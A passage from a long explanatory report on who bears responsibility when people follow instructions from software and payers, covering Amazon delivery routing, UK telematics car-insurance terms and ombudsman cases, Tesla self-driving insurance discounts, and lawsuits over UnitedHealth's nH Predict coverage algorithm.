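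That difficulty may not matter much in Nevada. A jury could decide that a careful truck driver would refuse to turn a trailer around in the dark, particularly against an employer's rule. It could then still find Amazon vicariously liable if it also found that Amazon controlled the driver. It could even blame both the driver and the app, since Altaye had two sets of instructions and could not obey both.

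### The companies' case

Kevin Foley, a lawyer who defends trucking companies, compares Amazon to someone who hires a cleaning service. Telling a cleaner what to do does not make you the cleaner's employer. The comparison works for instructions such as "clean the kitchen first", and taken individually, many of Amazon's requirements might look like that. It works less well for a customer who vets every cleaner, supplies the uniform and the van, films the work and can remove anyone who scores badly. Foley also doubts that Bradfield will set a precedent, because state laws differ and other cases will have different facts.

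Courts sometimes decide the question of control in a company's favour without a trial. Barclay Damon's *New York Trial Court Finds Uber Is Not Vicariously Liable* (2024) describes *Bongiovi v. Pulla*, a lawsuit over a crash with a car carrying an Uber passenger. Uber argued that the driver was not its employee and that it did not control him, and the court ruled for Uber. In another New York case (New York Courts, 2025), Uber argued that a driver was responsible for her "own means and methods". This argument is easier for Uber to make than for Amazon, because Uber drivers can often choose when to log in, while Amazon uses delivery firms whose drivers work set shifts in branded vans.

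*Uber Hit With $8.5M Verdict In 1st Fed. Sex Assault Bellwether* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona cleared Uber of negligence over rider safety but held it liable for a driver's alleged sexual assault of a passenger. In Bradfield, by contrast, most of the money was for the company's own negligence. A platform can therefore take reasonable care in training and screening its drivers and still have to pay for what one of them does.

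In May 2026, a judge at the US labour board approved the settlement over Ervin's drivers. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* treats this as a victory for Amazon. But the case concerned whether Amazon had to bargain with the drivers, so even a clear ruling for Amazon would not have determined how a court hearing an injury claim should apply its own state's control test.

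### When the driver is hurt or punished

Drivers can get hurt as well. Amazon told Murphy that drivers at its delivery firms had an incident rate of 8.9% in 2022, or about nine incidents per hundred drivers, below the industry average of 9.8%.

ABA Journal reports that Amazon requires its delivery firms to carry workers' compensation insurance, which covers medical care and part of lost wages without proof of fault. A driver hurt on a bad route can therefore claim benefits without showing that the route was bad. In return, employees usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. An injured driver who wants to sue Amazon may prefer that the court not treat Amazon as an employer, because in some states that status could protect it from negligence suits too.

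Drivers in Amazon's Flex programme use their own cars and work as independent contractors, so workers' compensation generally doesn't cover them. There may be hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, according to *Delivering Precarity* (2025), a report by NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights. In California, Proposition 22 requires platforms to provide accident insurance for app drivers, but this protection is narrower than what employees get.

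Drivers can also be fined. Traffic law generally penalises the person who makes an illegal turn, regardless of what the app displayed, much as pesticide law penalises the farmer who sprays. Parking tickets often go to the vehicle's owner instead, and the contracts between the companies then affect who pays.

Losing the work is often a bigger threat than a fine. Amazon's *Deactivation Policy* (2025) lets the company close a Flex driver's account for any material violation of its terms or policies, or for failing to meet its standards on safety, reliability, delivery quality or customer service. The driver need not have caused any damage. A driver who leaves the route to avoid a flooded road and delivers late might meet the safety standard but fail the reliability standard.

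Some drivers say they were penalized for delays that were not their fault. Eidelson reports that Deion Steppes, a driver at Ervin's firm, testified that Amazon marked him down for slow deliveries on a day when a customer had made threats with a shotgun. Another driver, Michael Leib, said Amazon promised to take a house off the route after a dog there bit him, but never did. Amazon says it does not expect drivers to deliver where they feel unsafe, and that they can report dogs in its app. A right to skip an unsafe address is much less useful if skipping it still lowers the driver's score.

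Ervin describes a firm facing the same problem. During a severe storm in Southern California in early 2023, Ervin sent an Amazon representative videos of closed, snowy roads and says the representative replied that "delivery must be attempted". Amazon was the firm's only customer, so Ervin sent the drivers out. Amazon cancelled the contract a few months later, citing safety violations that included faulty brakes. Ervin says Amazon was retaliating. Amazon says it monitors the weather and helps firms adjust their plans. A person gave this order, so the case is not evidence about routing software, but a firm with one customer would find an order from an app just as hard to refuse.

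Amazon told Murphy that its contracts leave delivery firms free to work for other customers and that many do. New Jersey alleges that this freedom means little in practice. In August 2026 the state sued Amazon under competition law, claiming that the company used its dominance as a buyer of delivery work to impose low pay and poor conditions, punished drivers who tried to unionise and stopped delivery firms from recruiting each other's drivers. Amazon denies this and says the firms "manage their drivers' workday and route execution", according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey Sues Amazon Alleging Poor Pay And Conditions for Drivers* (2026). A win for New Jersey would not make Amazon liable for crashes, but it would help explain why a firm might send vans into a storm that its owner thought too dangerous.

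## Compliance terms in telematics insurance

Car insurers also score drivers, but these drivers are the insurer's own customers. A *telematics* policy requires a motorist to let a device or phone record every journey, usually in return for a lower price. The insurer tells the motorist to keep to the speed limit, brake gently and leave the phone alone. These instructions are less specific than a delivery route.

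### From the device to the cancellation letter

YouDrive, a policy from the British insurance brand Hastings Direct, scores drivers out of 100 using data from a small wireless tag in the car and a paired phone app. The tag and app record speeding, harsh braking, fast acceleration, hard cornering and phone use, and drivers can check their score in the app. If the score gets close to 30, Hastings sends a warning. At 30 or below, it gives some drivers the option to pay more and tells others that it will cancel their policies.

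These terms appear in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5616616*, a 2025 decision by the body that resolves complaints from British consumers about financial firms. The driver who complained had advanced driving qualifications. His insurer, Hastings, cancelled his policy largely because of one 16-minute trip, which produced five speeding events and nine phone-handling events. He got five stars out of five for braking, acceleration and cornering on the same trip.

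Hastings warned him three days after that trip, but the trip had already triggered the cancellation. The ombudsman acknowledged this but rejected the complaint. In its general guidance, *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance*, the Financial Ombudsman Service says it usually considers cancellation fair if the customer had a reasonable chance to improve. This warning came too late to give him that chance, although speeding five times in 16 minutes is a serious lapse.

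Other insurers set different limits. General Accident's *Why do I need to achieve a Telematics score above 50?* tells customers that their policy will end if they score below 50 on three journeys within 30 days. 1st Central's *What happens if I have a low driving score?* says that a driver whose score falls below 50 may get three weeks to raise it. The scores are not comparable because each insurer calculates its own.

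### Duties, conditions and priced choices in the policy

The terms about recording can be stricter than those about driving. Ageas requires drivers to keep their phone paired with the tag, with Bluetooth on and more than 10% charge, throughout every journey. The Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-4936208* quotes the clause, which begins "To remain insured". Admiral can cancel a policy if the driver unplugs the device for more than 5% of the mileage or monitoring period, as it did in *DRN-5161347*. Under another Admiral policy, described in *DRN-5386996*, a driver who did not fit the unit within 15 days could lose the telematics discount.

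| What the policy requires | What the driver risks | Kind of term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hastings: no speeding or phone use | Cancellation | Duty |
| Hastings: a score above 30 | A higher price or cancellation | Priced choice for some drivers, condition for others |
| Ageas: a paired and charged phone on every journey | No payment after a crash | Condition |
| Admiral: a device that stays plugged in | Cancellation | Duty |
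| Admiral: a unit fitted within 15 days | Loss of the discount | Priced choice |

A driver insured by Hastings cannot tell in advance whether a low score will mean paying more or losing the policy, because Hastings decides which customers may keep their policy by paying more.

Telematics policies usually let people drive at night for a higher price, unless their score gets too low. General Accident counts the time of day and signs of fatigue towards the score, which it uses to set the price at renewal. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes a driver, Farhan, who had to drive at night for work and kept getting low scores. He said he would not have bought the policy if he had known that night driving counted. Some policies also charge for mileage. In Arizona, Oregon and Washington, the American insurer Lemonade charges a base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade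 Auto Insurance Review 2026*.

### What a low score costs

Suppose a driver pays £1,200 for a year's cover, and their driving score falls below the insurer's limit after six months. If the insurer lets the driver keep the cover at a 25% higher premium, the driver pays an extra £150 for the remaining six months.

If the insurer cancels instead, it might refund £600 less £50 in fees. Another insurer then charges £750 for the same six months, so the driver is £200 worse off. But if someone has already made a claim on the old policy, the insurer may refund nothing, and the driver is £750 worse off.

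A new driver in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5716945* lost much more that way. He had paid £3,361.65 up front in July 2024. In September he had a minor accident, and his insurer, Advantage, paid the other driver's claim. In November, Advantage told him it would cancel his policy because of his score of about 27 and his phone use. It gave him four weeks to find other cover and kept the whole premium. If he used all four weeks, he lost about £2,000 of cover he had paid for.

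Replacement cover often costs more as well. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4856245*, a driver said hers cost over £300 more. Auto Express, a car magazine, reported that drivers must declare an insurer's cancellation for as long as they drive, whereas insurers ask only about speeding convictions from the past five years. Hastings and Advantage let customers avoid this declaration by cancelling the policy themselves before the deadline. As a result, few people with a low score ever test whether the insurer was right.

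### When the score is wrong

If a driver brakes hard because a child runs into the road, the device records the harsh braking but not the child. If the driver's score was already 32, the stop might take it below 30 and, in the example above, cost between £150 and £750.

The score is more likely to influence less obvious decisions, such as whether to brake sharply for an amber light or roll through it, than emergencies. Drivers don't think about their insurance premium when a child is in front of the car. One harsh stop should make little difference to a driver with a good score, so the problem mainly affects drivers whose scores are close to the limit.

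Complaining may not help them. When the ombudsman service assesses a complaint about a low score, it checks that the data are accurate and that the customer had a chance to improve. An accurate record of a justified emergency stop would pass the accuracy check, though the service also decides what is fair overall and could take the child into account. The service asks insurers how much each kind of event counts towards the score, but does not share the answer with the customer.

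Drivers' complaints are more likely to succeed when the data are wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service gives the example of Maria, whose insurer cancelled her policy for allegedly driving at 125 mph in rush hour, although her small hatchback had a top speed of 112 mph. The service told the insurer to remove the cancellation from her record, pay the extra cost of her new policy and give her £200. In its decision *DRN-4616852*, a car's recorded location jumped from one road to another and back within seconds, which made a legal speed look like speeding. The ombudsman was not persuaded that the insurer could fairly rely on those data.

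A policyholder's score can also reflect someone else's driving, even when the data about the car is accurate. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5901142*, a policyholder blamed his low score partly on his brother, who had his own insurance and sometimes drove the car. The ombudsman held that the policyholder had taken that risk by lending the car after a warning.

### Does scoring make people drive more safely?

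Feedback and money seem to change how people drive. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) compared the messages insurers usually send with programmes in which drivers worked on one goal at a time. All three programmes offered up to $100 for safe driving, according to Penn Medicine, part of the researchers' university.

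Over 12 weeks, speeding fell by up to 13%, hard braking by up to 21% and rapid acceleration by up to 25%, according to a summary by eDriving, a driver-safety company. Handheld phone use did not change. This is disappointing for insurers, which often cancel policies over phone use, but the threat of losing cover is a stronger incentive than a chance of earning $100.

The trial did not show whether drivers had fewer crashes, and could hardly have done so in 12 weeks. If one driver in 20 crashes each year, 1,000 drivers have only about 12 crashes in that time. Reliably detecting a 10% reduction would take well over 100,000 drivers in each group. An earlier trial, *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021), lasted 28 weeks but likewise measured speeding, acceleration and braking rather than crashes. Insurers have records of far more crashes,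 but careful drivers may be more willing to accept monitoring, so comparing telematics customers with everyone else could exaggerate the benefit.

Scores can also encourage unnecessary driving. In the Hastings case, the ombudsman warned the company not to give the impression that customers should make extra journeys to raise their scores, because every journey adds risk.

### Refusing a claim when the breach did no harm

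Early one morning in April 2024, a vehicle hit a stationary car insured by Ageas. The policyholder's phone had not recorded the journey there because it had gone into power-saving mode the evening before, with its Bluetooth off. Ageas refused to pay for the damage. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5563273*, the ombudsman sided with Ageas because the policy term was clear and specific. He did not discuss whether the missing recording had anything to do with the crash.

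The *Insurance Act 2015* restricts refusals of this kind in the United Kingdom. Under the old law, breaking a *warranty*, a strict promise in an insurance contract, ended the insurer's liability even if the policyholder later put things right. Under section 10 of the Act, a breach only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot rely on the breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The Act's official notes give the example of a house that floods while a window has the wrong type of lock. The insurer should pay, because the right lock would not have kept the water out.

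The policyholder has to show that the breach *could not* have made the loss more likely. If a burglar came through the front door, the insurer might still argue that a weak window lock had made a burglary more likely. An insurer cannot remove this protection in a consumer contract.

Applied to the stationary car, section 11 raises three issues:

- Does the term define "the risk as a whole"? If so, section 11 does not apply. The notes expect this exception to cover a ban on commercial use of a vehicle. Ageas could argue that monitoring is just as basic to a telematics policy.
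- Does recording journeys tend to reduce a particular kind of loss? The trials suggest that monitored drivers take fewer risks, so it may reduce crashes that the policyholder causes.
- Could the missing recording have made this crash more likely? It is hard to see how a phone without Bluetooth could make another vehicle hit a stationary car, though Ageas might reply that the data could have shown whether the policyholder had stopped somewhere dangerous.

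If section 11 does not apply because the term only gives the insurer information, a rule from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, may still protect the consumer. Under *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, it is unreasonable for an insurer to reject a consumer's claim for breach of a condition outside sections 10 and 11 "unless the circumstances of the claim are connected to the breach". According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the ombudsman service used this rule against an insurer that had refused a phone claim because the customer had not had the phone blocked. The driver of the stationary car had a good argument for similar treatment.

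Insurers can argue that missing data are connected to a claim because the claim is harder to investigate without them. An ombudsman accepted much the same reasoning in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4697146*. The driver had sent his insurer, Advantage, no data for about 130 days. After a warning, he recorded two trips with poor driving, then nothing for the four days up to his crash. An investigator at the service thought the missing data were not material to the loss, but the ombudsman overruled her, finding that the driver had probably misused the system.

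Advantage's clause was fairer than Ageas's because it let the company refuse repairs only if someone had deliberately tampered with or misused the device and the driver was also at fault for the accident. Under that clause, the insurer would probably have paid the owner of the stationary car.

Drivers can also win by showing that the device failed. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4745586*, Ageas recorded about 40 journeys in June, ten in July and two in August. The driver produced supermarket receipts from throughout August, and Ageas did not answer the service's questions. The ombudsman decided that the device had probably been faulty. Few people can reconstruct a month's driving so well.

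The first judgment to consider section 11, *MOK v Argo* (2024), may make it easier for insurers to refuse claims. A cargo policy required a surveyor to inspect pipelines and certify that they were clean. The surveyor inspected them but did not provide a certificate in time. Mrs Justice Dias said that a court should ask whether complying with the whole term could have reduced the risk, even if the policyholder broke only part of it. Her comments do not bind other courts, because the claim had already failed for other reasons. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that some may find her comments hard to reconcile with the purpose of section 11.

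On that reading, insurers would benefit from putting several requirements in one clause. Suppose a clause requires safe tyres and a charged phone, and a driver with perfect tyres and an uncharged phone skids on ice. Complying with the whole clause could reduce the risk of skidding, so the insurer might refuse the claim because the phone was uncharged.

American law varies by state. New York generally allows an insurer to rely on a broken warranty only if the breach materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers. The Texas Supreme Court went further in *Puckett v. U.S. Fire Insurance* (1984), in which an aircraft had crashed after its required inspection lapsed. The insurer had to pay because pilot error caused the crash.

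### Why the injured person still gets paid

Drivers who break a telematics term can lose the payout for damage to their own cars, but an injured pedestrian can usually still collect. British law makes drivers insure against injuring other people, and *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 148* (1988) prevents insurers from limiting that compulsory cover by the time of day or the "particular apparatus" the vehicle carries. A night curfew therefore cannot defeat the pedestrian's claim. A requirement to carry a telematics device probably cannot either, although it is less clear whether a phone with a flat battery counts as missing apparatus.

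The insurer can then recover the money from the driver. For example, if a driver breaks a curfew and injures a pedestrian who wins £300,000, the insurer pays the pedestrian and may claim that sum from the driver. If the driver has only £5,000, the insurer bears most of the loss, but the driver may be left with nothing. Section 151 of the Act has a similar effect if the driver was not insured to drive the car, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor insurance*.

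Under this arrangement, the insurer bears the risk that a driver cannot pay, and it can spread the cost among its customers. By contrast, if a delivery firm has too little insurance and a court finds that the platform does not control the drivers, the injured person may bear the loss.

### Fleet policies and camera alerts

A business that insures a fleet can give up more of its protection than a motorist can. Sections 16 and 17 of the *Insurance Act 2015* allow a business policy to exclude section 11 if the term is clear and the insurer has drawn the business's attention to it beforehand.

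Suppose a term in a haulage policy requires drivers to stop within 15 minutes of a drowsiness alert from the cab camera, and the firm to send the insurer a weekly log of alerts. A driver gets an alert, stops and sleeps. The firm forgets to send the log, and the rested driver later skids on ice. If the policy excludes section 11, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. Even if it doesn't, the insurer could use *MOK v Argo* to argue that the term as a whole reduces the risk of crashes.

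Courts can enforce such terms strictly. *Breach Of Warranty And Condition Precedent Means No Liability For Insurer* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes a Court of Appeal case about a cold-storage firm whose policy required it to trade on terms that limited its liability to £250 a tonne. The firm failed to include those terms in its contract with a meat producer, and some of the meat went mouldy. The court held that the insurer owed nothing and that section 11 did not protect the firm.

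The lorry driver has no contract with the insurer, but the employer requires the driver to obey the alert. An employer that could lose its cover over an ignored alert has good reason to punish drivers who ignore one, even if the camera has mistaken a yawn for sleep. A better term would let the driver record why the alert was wrong. It would also make cover depend on whether the firm runs a reasonable system for dealing with alerts, so that one missed alert would not put the whole fleet's insurance in doubt.

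### Cheaper insurance when the car drives itself

In January 2026, Lemonade began selling a policy that charges Tesla owners about 50% less for each mile they drive with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the company feeds data from the car into pricing models that distinguish human from automated driving. Lemonade offered the policy in Arizona first and scheduled Oregon for February. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes Full Self-Driving as driver assistance, which means a person has to supervise it.

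Drivers can choose to take the wheel for a small extra charge. If a manual mile costs 6 cents and an automated one costs 3 cents, driving manually through 20 miles of heavy rain adds 60 cents to the bill, and few people would risk a crash to save that amount.

Tesla's own insurance offers at most 10% off certain parts of the premium, and drivers get the full discount if they use the system at least half the time, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Suppose those parts cost $100 a month, and an owner has used the system for 510 of the last 1,000 miles. If the owner had taken over for 20 of those 510 miles, the share would have fallen to 49%, putting some of the $10 discount at risk. A driver close to the threshold therefore has a stronger reason to leave the system on than one who pays by the mile.

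Lemonade justifies its price with Tesla's safety figures. *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* cites seven times fewer major collisions and five times fewer collisions away from highways. These figures could overstate the benefit if drivers take over in the hardest conditions, because the most dangerous miles would then count as human-driven. A crash just after a driver takes over is especially hard to classify. But Lemonade pays for crashes, so it loses money if its discount is too large.

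Tesla supplies the software, and Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla updates it. If an update made the software worse, the discount would still encourage people to use it until Lemonade noticed and changed the price.

### Driving data from people who never bought a telematics policy

Driving data has affected some American drivers' premiums even though they never agreed to a telematics policy. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors collected data on drivers' behaviour and precise locations through their cars and sold it without their informed consent. Some of it went to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. In January 2026, the commission finalised an order that bars General Motors from giving such data to those agencies for five years.

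Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data company, Arity, in January 2025, alleging that they had paid phone app makers to include software that secretly tracked people's movements. Allstate said it collected data with consent. Drivers who sign a telematics policy at least know that hard braking may cost them money, and they can look up their scores. If the allegations are right, drivers tracked through the apps were charged for not meeting driving standards they had never been shown.

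## Clinical pathways, payers' algorithms and professional judgement

A car insurer instructs the policyholder, whereas health insurers more often instruct doctors or their own staff, and the patient bears the consequences. How strictly doctors and staff must follow an instruction depends on the kind of document or program it comes from.

### Guidelines, protocols, pathways and coverage algorithms

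A clinical *guideline* recommends treatment for a condition. Doctors can depart from it without breaching a contract, although a patient's lawyer may use it as evidence of the standard of care. A *hospital protocol* tells staff what to do in a particular situation, such as when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses usually have to follow it as part of their job.

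A payer's *clinical pathway* is a short list of preferred treatments, chosen from the many that a guideline allows, and the payer may give doctors a bonus for using them. A *coverage algorithm* estimates what care the insurer should pay for, or for how long. Doctors do not have to follow the estimate, but a patient may lose funding if the doctor disagrees with it.

| Source of the instruction | Who is bound | What departing can cost them |
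| --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline | Nobody, by contract | An explanation in court if the patient is harmed |
| Hospital protocol | Nurses and other staff | Discipline |
| Payer's pathway | The doctor's practice | A bonus |
| Coverage algorithm | The insurer's case manager, if the insurer enforces it | A poor evaluation or the job |

Anthem, a large American insurer, started a cancer pathway programme in 2014 that paid practices $350 a month for each patient on a recommended drug regimen. Practices could choose another regimen and forgo the payment, which is a fairly mild form of financial pressure. American cancer doctors often buy drugs and charge insurers a percentage on top, which rewards them for choosing expensive ones. At a 6% mark-up, a $10,000 drug earns the practice $600 and a $2,000 drug earns it $120. A $350 bonus for the cheaper drug removes most of that $480 difference.

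Anthem's test applied to each patient separately. Other pathway programmes set a threshold for the whole practice, often about 80% of patients. This leaves room for unusual cases but can make one more exception much more expensive for a practice that is just meeting the threshold. Suppose a practice has 100 patients, exactly 80 of them on the pathway, and earns $350 a month for each of those 80 only if it meets the threshold. Taking one more patient off the pathway would cost the practice $28,000 that month, compared with $350 under Anthem's rule.

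### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The best-documented dispute over a coverage algorithm concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He was insured by UnitedHealthcare through a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. According to his estate's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), UnitedHealthcare paid for his nursing-home care from 1 July but stopped on about 20 July, after two and a half weeks of physiotherapy. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. The insurer rejected his appeal, saying that he could feed himself and needed little help with grooming. Healthcare Dive reports that his family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later.

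The complaint blames nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. From this it estimates how long the patient will stay and sets a target date for discharge.

Such an estimate can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for one patient. If similar patients stayed between eight and 40 days, and 17 on average, a prediction of 17 days is little help in judging whether this patient can climb the stairs at home. Past stays may also have been shorter than patients needed. If the database includes people whose insurers stopped paying early, the program may learn from those decisions and predict short stays for others.

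UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a planning tool whose other outputs include the progress a patient may make, the help they will need at home and their chance of returning to hospital. Staff can use these to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

### The 1% target

*Care coordinators*, mostly nurses and therapists who deal with the patient and the nursing home, use the predictions. STAT, a health-news site, reported that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the program projected, and later tightened it to 1%. The families allege that the company disciplined and fired coordinators who departed from the predictions, even if the patient needed more care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026)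 denies this.

For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The target would be more workable as an average across a coordinator's patients, but still tight. Twenty patients with predicted stays of 17 days would total 340 days, and the coordinator could exceed that by only 3.4 days. One patient who needed ten extra days would put the coordinator over the target unless others went home early.

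UnitedHealth says nH Predict cannot deny care because coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them. Coordinators who cannot tell whether a stay is still medically necessary refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny cover. The company employs about 122 of these physicians and some 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays.

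Even on this account, the prediction can affect a patient's chance of wrongly losing cover. Coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a stay should continue, though UnitedHealth says the final schedule depends on their clinical judgement. If each review carried a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's cover, a patient reviewed three times before going home would face a risk of about 27%.

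A target could add to this effect. Coordinators who worry about their own evaluations can refer a doubtful case to a physician instead of approving another week. The coordinators would not have denied anything themselves, and the physician might honestly believe that the software played no part. Whether the prediction bound coordinators therefore depends mainly on what happened to those who kept approving longer stays.

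### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the families' case proceed. Medicare patients must normally go through four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of these patients had finished. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them because the families alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials to patients who won an appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the end, which, if true, meant that almost nobody could finish.

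The judge then dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair practices. To decide them, he would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions were reasonable, a question federal Medicare standards already govern. Federal law therefore displaced the state law the families relied on, an effect known as *pre-emption*.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court could compare that promise with the company's conduct without deciding what Medicare should cover.

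This is a narrow basis for a case about wrongly denied care, because it concerns who made the decision, not whether the decision was right. A family could lose even over a terrible decision if a physician had made it unaided. An insurer could also avoid similar claims in future by deleting the sentence, although federal rules would still require it to use qualified reviewers.

Each side could read the wording in its favour. Care coordinators are arguably "clinical services staff", so UnitedHealth could say it kept its promise even if they followed the software closely. The families could reply that people who risk their jobs by disagreeing with a prediction are not making the decision. No court has ruled on that yet.

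Evidence about coordinators' pay may help to settle the question. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The families can therefore compare practices before and after the company adopted nH Predict in July 2019. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the program. The increase is suspicious, but it cannot be attributed to the program alone because the company changed its contractor and its review process at the same time.

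The families won at least part of the documents they requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They can find out what the company told its staff to do with the program's predictions. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules, so the families will have trouble showing why it made a prediction.

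The argument has since moved to damages. The families say in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance. This suits a class action because all members can claim the same kind of loss, whereas nursing-home bills differ from family to family. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the change on 1 September.

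A trial is at least a year away. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, with the case expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In the September order, the court invited both sides to propose later dates. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In August 2025 a judge allowed claims against it for breach of contract and fraud to proceed, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

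### Why reversed denials are not an error rate

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on its claim that appeals reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged. UnitedHealth disputes the figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases, or with doctors willing to help, are probably more likely to appeal.

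The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, plans bought under the Affordable Care Act. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives better figures for Medicare Advantage. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for *prior authorisation* (approval before treatment). Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

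That makes about 384,000 appeals and 307,000 reversals. Based on the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. The doctor may have since sent in missing records, or the patient may have got worse. A prediction program's error rate would also have to include the cases in which the insurer approved too much care, which nobody appeals.

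A better method is to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody challenged. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorisation in their sample met Medicare's coverage rules. The denials dated from June 2019, just before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, and covered all kinds of treatment, so the result doesn't measure the program's accuracy. It suggests that insurers made many mistakes without the program, and that 80% of appealed denials can be reversed even when a much smaller share of all denials are wrong.

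### The doctor who complies without protest

A doctor can disagree with a payer's decision and still be responsible for what happens to the patient. The leading case is *Wickline v. State of California*, which a Californian appeal court decided in 1986. Lois Wickline had surgery for a blocked artery in 1977 and developed complications. Her surgeon asked Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for eight more days in hospital, but it approved four. The surgeon discharged her after those four days and did not ask for more. She returned nine days later with a badly infected leg, and surgeons had to amputate it.

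Wickline sued the state and won at trial, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. It held that the decision to discharge her belonged to her doctors, who could have asked Medi-Cal for another extension. In a much-quoted passage, it said that a doctor who accepts a payer's limit without protest, against their own medical judgement, keeps the ultimate responsibility for the patient and "cannot point to the health care payor as the liability scapegoat".

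Wickline had not sued her surgeon, and the medical witnesses agreed that the discharge met the standards of the time. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a doctor in that position would be liable, so the passage is less authoritative than its fame suggests. The court also said that payers can be liable if defects in their cost-control systems lead to medically inappropriate decisions.

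The rule gives doctors a good reason to object. They can appeal, send the payer more evidence and warn the patient about the risk of leaving. But this takes hours for which nobody pays them, and it may protect the doctor better than the patient. Lokken's physician disagreed with the insurer, according to the complaint, and his cover still ended. (Researchers have used mock juries to study how people judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice, but a payer's refusal is harder to reject because it comes with a bill.)

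A second Californian case, *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990), moved some of the responsibility back to payers. A psychiatric patient's doctor wanted to keep him in hospital for three to four weeks, but the insurer stopped paying after about ten days. The patient left and killed himself. The appeal court held that a jury could find the insurer's refusal to be a substantial cause of his death, even though a doctor had signed the discharge. It treated *Wickline*'s broader remarks about doctors as unnecessary to the decision in that earlier case.

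### When federal law shields the payer

Many American patients cannot rely on *Wilson*, because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most health plans that private employers provide and displaces many claims under state law. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court applied ERISA to two patients who said their insurers had harmed them by refusing to pay. Juan Davila's plan would not cover the painkiller his doctor had prescribed, so he took a cheaper one and suffered a severe reaction. Ruby Calad's plan refused to pay for the longer hospital stay her doctor recommended after surgery, and she developed complications at home.

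The court unanimously held that ERISA pre-empted both claims. Patients in such plans can sue for the benefit the plan should have provided, but generally not for the injury that followed. If Wickline had been in such a plan, and four more days in hospital would have cost $12,000, she might have recovered that amount but nothing for the loss of her leg.

Medicare Advantage members are subject to a different federal law with a similar effect, as the dismissed claims against UnitedHealth show. A patient with no effective claim against the payer may still be able to sue the doctor for negligence, because state malpractice law usually still applies. A doctor who disagreed with the payer's instruction may therefore bear most of the legal risk it creates.

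### Rules that keep a clinician in the decision

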